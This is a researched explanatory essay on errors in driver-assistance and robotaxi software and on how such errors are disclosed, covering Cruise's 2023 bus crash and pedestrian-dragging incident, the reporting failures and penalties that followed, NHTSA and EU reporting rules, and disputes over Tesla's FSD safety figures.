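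Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles before August 2025 without this fault, and then one release made some of them drive past stopped school buses. Engineers can recover part of the old evidence by running the new version on recorded drives. If it does not brake falsely anywhere in 3 million recorded km, that is nearly as good as driving the distance again, provided the engineers did not use the same recordings to train or adjust it, as Uber may have done with the Tempe crash.

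### Running new software silently in customers' cars

A carmaker with many cars on the road can collect the distance much faster. It installs the new software alongside the old software but does not connect it to the brakes. The new software processes the same sensor data and records when it would have braked. Tesla has used this method for years and calls it shadow mode. If the new software would have made an emergency stop but the driver carried on safely without braking, the event was probably a false activation. If the driver braked hard and the new software would not have, it may have missed a hazard.

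A million cars driven 15,000 km a year cover about 41 million km a day, so they complete 3 million km in less than two hours. The sun would be in roughly the same place for all of that time. A fault that depends on long winter shadows will not appear in July, so a silent run has to last several seasons to cover the conditions that owners complain about. Most companies wait much less time than that between releases.

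Missed detections are harder to find this way because attentive drivers usually brake before AEB needs to, so the emergency never develops. Engineers have to calculate what the software would have done if the driver had not reacted, which brings back the uncertainties of simulation.

The method also needs cars whose computers can run two programs at once and store useful records, which include camera images. Volkswagen told NHTSA that most of its current platforms could not store camera data because they lacked the processing power and memory. A new model with different cameras has no existing fleet to learn from. Li Auto had this problem when it launched the L9 Pro with new cameras and another company's chip.

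Volkswagen was commenting on another idea NHTSA considered, which was to require cars to save key data whenever AEB cut their speed by more than 20 km/h. The NTSB and IIHS supported it, but Honda, Hyundai and the Alliance opposed it, and NHTSA left it out of the standard. An owner whose car stops on an empty road therefore still has no guarantee that the car will record why. Anyone can respond to NHTSA's November 2026 request for data on false braking, but only the carmakers know both how often their cars braked for nothing and how far those cars had driven.

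## Cruise's withheld crash details and the rules on disclosure

The public learns about software errors mainly from what companies choose to publish or what the law makes them report. In March 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, hit a bus in San Francisco, and the company explained the error in detail. That October, another of its driverless cars dragged an injured woman along a street, but Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports, and California took the company's driverless cars off the road.

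### A bus that bends in the middle

On 23 March 2023 an articulated city bus, which has two sections linked by a flexible joint, pulled out of a stop in front of a Cruise car and then halted. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Nobody was hurt. If the car was braking at 8 metres per second squared when it hit the stationary bus, it needed to start braking about a quarter of a second earlier to avoid the crash.

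Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains the delay. The sensors at first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front. The software kept predicting the motion of the hidden front section, calculated that it was still moving forward, and inferred that the rear would follow, even though the rear section was visibly slowing down.

A driver would have braked for the back of the bus. A driver who thought about the front would have known that the sections are joined, so if the rear was slowing, the front was too. The software reasoned in the wrong direction, using a guess about the front, which it could not detect, to predict the movement of the rear, which it could.

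Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the software also rejected lidar data that had located the bus correctly. Neither Cruise's filing nor its blog post mentions lidar, but her claim fits their account, because the software could have followed its prediction only by giving the measurements less weight. The facts fit less well with her broader explanation that the crash was an example of model drift, in which the world changes after engineers have trained a model, for instance when a fleet encounters a new type of bus. Cruise's cars encountered these buses every day, and the fault first appeared in a software release ten weeks before the crash.

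Cruise updated the fleet within two days and recalled the software in 300 cars, although it had found no other such collision in over a million driverless miles. Its filing gives the cause, the conditions and the date of the faulty release, while Waymo left the cause field blank in its recall notices.

An earlier Cruise crash, in June 2022, also followed a wrong prediction. A Cruise car was turning left across an intersection when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked in the middle of the turn, and the oncoming car went straight on and hit it. IEEE Spectrum reports that people in both cars were injured. According to Cruise, the other car was travelling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane reserved for buses and right turns, and this was the only such event in more than 123,000 driverless left turns. A human driver would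 also expect a car in that lane to turn right, but not at 40 mph. Turning right at that speed with a radius of 10 metres would require a sideways acceleration of about 32 metres per second squared, more than three times what tyres can provide.

### A pedestrian under the car

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light. A woman crossing ahead of them against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled. Cruise (2024) later released a report by its outside lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, with a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent.

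| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control activates because her body is resisting the car |
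| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph |

Before the Nissan hit her, the software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and their predicted paths crossed. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether one might knock the other into it. The car sped up slightly after the collision beside it.

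Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the woman too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, which together exceed the 2.9 seconds available after the Nissan hit her. But a braking car takes longer to reach her than one that keeps its speed, so the driver would have had more time than this comparison suggests. By Exponent's stopping calculation, the car had to begin braking only 0.78 seconds before the impact, which leaves a driver 2.1 seconds to react. Someone who reacted in 1.5 seconds, the time the NTSB allowed in the Uber case, would have stopped in time. That driver would have had to notice the collision in the next lane, and Exponent lists glare and the windscreen pillar among the reasons some would not. Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck her". Most drivers probably could not have avoided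 her, but this is less certain for a reference driver.

The dragging is much easier to judge, because any alert driver would have felt the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

The software detected the collision but wrongly recorded it as a side impact. It located the impact from the last tracked position of the object it had hit. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop and the car would have stayed where it was, but after a side impact it was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane. Although it was already in that lane, a map error caused the software not to accept its position as a place to stop.

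A camera on the side of the car recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The car finally stopped because of a mismatch between its wheel speeds. Without such a mismatch, Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

A driver would have reasoned that a person who was in front of the car a moment ago and is now out of sight may be underneath it. Engineers could write a rule that keeps the car still whenever someone nearby disappears from view, but it would sometimes leave the car in the road when nobody was under it. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many collisions because a stopped car can block traffic or cause another crash. After a collision, the rule would still be justified, because blocking traffic for a few minutes does far less harm than dragging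 a person.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers the collision software in 950 cars and estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance would be about 5% at a rate of one per 100 million miles and about 39% at one per 10 million. The higher rate therefore fits Cruise's record better.

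### Who learned of the dragging, and when

At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer posted that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees had received this information by 10:30, when Cruise first met with a regulator about the crash.

| Audience | What Cruise gave them on 3 October | How they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended as the car reached her, and a statement that the car had stopped at once | Forbes quoted a city politician on 6 October; Cruise confirmed it on 24 October |
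| NHTSA | A video that cut out during an online meeting, then the full video, then a written report that omitted the dragging | From the full video, that afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars | A video at an online meeting; the two sides disagree about how much of it played | From another agency; Cruise sent the full video on 13 October |
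| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides | A phone call that did not mention it | From the full video, on 19 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | The full video, several times | They noticed the movement that afternoon and asked |

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with an error in the first news reports, which blamed the Cruise car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. Cruise could have corrected this without continuing to tell reporters that its car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. Staff repeated that claim into the afternoon, hours after senior managers had discussed the car dragging the pedestrian.

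Cruise planned to show regulators the full video and answer questions, reasoning that "the video speaks for itself". The plan failed when the presenter lost his internet connection. At the NHTSA meeting he also paused the video at the impact to take questions and, according to two people there, never restarted it. No one told the regulators what they had missed, although the company's own preparation notes described the car's second movement as the "biggest issue".

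Cruise initially left the dragging out of its written reports, where connection problems were no excuse. NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and two senior company lawyers who had discussed the dragging that morning received the draft for approval. In the ten-day report, Cruise said there was nothing to update. It did not describe the dragging until 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

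### The lawyers' findings and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead them. Its best evidence is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within three hours of the meeting and showed it to city officials the same afternoon, which it would have had little reason to do if it planned to hide the dragging from the DMV.

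The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but no regulators. A forensic examination could not establish which video the California DMV saw, but the DMV stated in its order that the footage ended with the car's first stop. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the law firm's clients included GM, and that its report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's.

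The finding is persuasive about the video but less so about everything else. Two employees told the lawyers that a colleague who had been at the DMV meeting was relieved that the officials had not noticed the dragging. Even if Cruise had no plan to deceive the officials, it may have hoped they would not ask. Cruise also gave reporters a statement that its communications managers knew was false.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced on 24 October that it was suspending Cruise's driverless permits immediately. One reason the DMV gave was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere.

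Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. That November, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The admission is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' milder account. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise paid another $1.5 million and had to report regularly on its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and safety benchmarks for at least two years. It also corrected four earlier crash reports. Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000, and they settled for $112,500.

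The three penalties total about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxis, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The crash was therefore not the only reason the service ended, but losing the California permits and the regulators' trust hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

### What companies must report now

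Cruise broke NHTSA's June 2021 Standing General Order on crash reporting. The order applies to named companies and covers crashes that involve an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed together while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. They no longer have to report a crash with Level 2 assistance merely because a vehicle was towed, and they have to report a minor crash of an automated car only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The longer deadline is defensible, because a report written within a day will often be incomplete. The extra time would have made no difference to Cruise, whose staff had the facts before they filed anything.

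False braking mostly falls outside the order. A car that brakes for a shadow and hits nothing has not crashed. Automatic emergency braking and ordinary cruise control are not Level 2 functions, so even a crash that they cause is exempt unless the driver also had assisted steering switched on. Applied to cases from other companies, the current order gives these results:

| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
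|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's L9 stops for a billboard and another car hits it (if it had happened in the US) | Yes, if assisted steering was on | The airbags went off |
| Teslas slow for nothing on highways | No | No crash |
| Hondas brake for nothing and other cars hit them | Usually not | Emergency braking alone is not Level 2 |
| Waymo cars drive into closed freeway lanes | No | No crash |

Other duties, such as recalls, fill part of the gap. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) covers false braking in 1,194 cars. Sometimes the software misjudged a vehicle following closely behind, and sometimes it responded wrongly to something ahead. The filing came too late to warn anyone, because it ended an investigation that NHTSA had opened in 2022 and Cruise had already stopped using the affected software.

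Carmakers also send NHTSA quarterly counts of customer complaints, including a category for forward collision avoidance, under a separate early-warning rule. NHTSA treats those counts as confidential, which helps explain why the public could see fewer than 5% of the reports about Tesla's braking until NHTSA closed its case.

California gets more information about driverless cars, but in 2023 it required its detailed collision form only for cars on a testing permit. Cruise concluded that it did not have to file one in October because its car was operating on a deployment permit, the kind a company needs for commercial service. The rules therefore required less crash reporting from a more mature service. In 2025 the DMV proposed requiring regular reports of hard braking and of cars that stop and block traffic, which would cover many false activations that don't cause a crash. Since July 2026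 California police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. None of these rules apply to ordinary cars with emergency braking.

European rules require more reporting on driver assistance. UN Regulation 171 requires the manufacturer of a system that steers and controls speed to monitor it in use, notify the approval authority of safety-critical events, and report at least once a year. This comes closer to covering false braking, because an event can be safety-critical without being a crash. But the reports go to the authority, not the public, and Regulation 152, on emergency braking, has no similar requirement. With an online questionnaire for drivers, the French ministry tried to collect information that no rule required carmakers to report.

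New cars in the EU must also carry an event data recorder, which saves data from the last seconds before a crash. It normally starts when the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Even a full emergency stop changes it by only about 5 km/h in that time. A car that brakes for no reason therefore leaves no record unless something then hits it hard or the manufacturer has chosen to store more data.

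### Tesla's safety figures

The Standing General Order also does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so nobody can turn its crash counts into rates to compare companies. Companies can publish their own rates, but no regulator checks them.

Tesla's safety claims were publicly disputed in 2026. Its finance chief had described a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's most advanced driver assistance, as ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk had shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. The two figures do not quite agree, since 85% fewer crashes is about a sevenfold reduction and a tenfold reduction would be 90%. On 28 May Reuters published an investigation of the statistics that quoted former Tesla workers who had labelled video from the cars. On 16 June Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine the claims, in a letter that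 sets out four objections (Office of Senator Markey (2026)).

The most serious problem is that Tesla counted its own crashes only when an airbag went off but compared them with national data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group. If airbags go off in half of all tow-away crashes, a system as safe as people would look twice as safe. Federal data on airbag crashes exist, so Tesla could have made the direct comparison. Tesla also compared its cars with the whole US fleet, which is much older and has fewer safety features. Both choices make FSD's advantage look larger, though neither shows that FSD is dangerous.

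The objection to Tesla's time window is less one-sided. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA uses 30. Tesla says five seconds captures crashes in which the driver took over or the system disengaged shortly beforehand. Thirty seconds suits a reporting rule meant to catch every relevant crash, but it would also attribute to FSD a crash in which the driver switched it off, drove normally for 20 seconds and then hit someone. Tesla could settle the matter by publishing the crash rate for both windows.

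Finally, Tesla relies on data that its cars transmit, and a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends it. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor connections and damage may affect the data it captures. The company has not shown how many crashes are missing as a result, and these are likely to be among the worst.

The letter gives less attention to a problem that would remain if Tesla corrected all four. FSD requires a driver to supervise it, so its crash record measures the software and the driver together. Poor software could have an excellent record if a careful driver took over before every mistake. Waymo's figures come from cars without a driver, so they can support claims about the software that Tesla's cannot.

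The former workers described clips in which cars nearly struck children or failed to pull over for emergency vehicles. People who review clips for training probably see a disproportionate number of failures, so these accounts show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

NHTSA had said in a May 2026 notice that the order was an early-warning mechanism for finding defects and was never meant to support comparisons between companies. Senator Markey's office replied that this confirmed the problem. Both are right about what the order does, but if companies advertise safety rates, someone with access to the underlying data should be able to check them. The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, road type and the method behind any published claim, and to add events without a crash, including sudden unplanned stops.

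### Who needs to know what

New owners need a short, concrete warning, such as "the car may brake for large pictures of vehicles," and a notice when an update changes that behavior. A general statement that "the system has limitations" does not help drivers decide when to keep a foot near the accelerator. Li Auto was more candid than most companies about its billboard error, but it did not tell owners whether the error could happen again.

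Regulators need the recordings, the software version and the distance driven, because they have to find the cause and estimate how often it recurs. Researchers need less detail about each crash and more about ordinary driving, such as how many shadows the cars passed without braking.

People in the car behind are in the weakest position because they did not choose the software and cannot look up the record of every car ahead. A published report would do little for them on the road, so they depend on the regulator to act on what it receives. After a crash, both drivers and their insurers need access to the braking car's stored data.

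Companies have some good reasons to withhold details of crashes and software errors. Video can show injured people and identify drivers, and Cruise's concern about releasing footage of a badly hurt woman was reasonable. Exact details of a weakness could help someone exploit it, as Ben Nassi's group warned about hacked billboards. Early facts can be wrong. A company that searches harder for errors will also find more of them, and may look worse than one that does not search. A rule that counts errors without accounting for distance driven would make such comparisons even less fair, because larger fleets would tend to report more errors.

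Of the reasons for withholding crash details, trade secrecy needs the most scrutiny. Tesla routinely redacts details of its crash reports to NHTSA as confidential business information. In a 2025 court case over The Washington Post's request for the data, it argued that competitors could use the software versions to work out how well each one performed. That harm to Tesla is real, but how well each version performs is part of the product's safety record rather than its design, and it is what regulators, buyers and road users most need to know.

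The Exponent reconstruction shows that a company can explain a software error without revealing the technical details it wants to keep confidential. The published version has long blacked-out passages about Cruise's sensors and software, yet a reader can still follow how a raised leg led to the wrong kind of stop. Cruise released it only after losing its permits, but nothing in it depended on their loss. The March bus filing had explained a different error just as clearly in three pages.

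Reporting every false activation in full would be impractical, because even rare events add up across a fleet and most reports would describe a second of needless braking. A workable rule would require each carmaker to submit the number of hard automatic stops without a collision, the distance driven, and a sample of recordings chosen by the regulator. The regulator could publish the rates by model and software version and keep the recordings confidential. Because many current cars cannot store the images needed for these recordings, the rule would have to start with new models.
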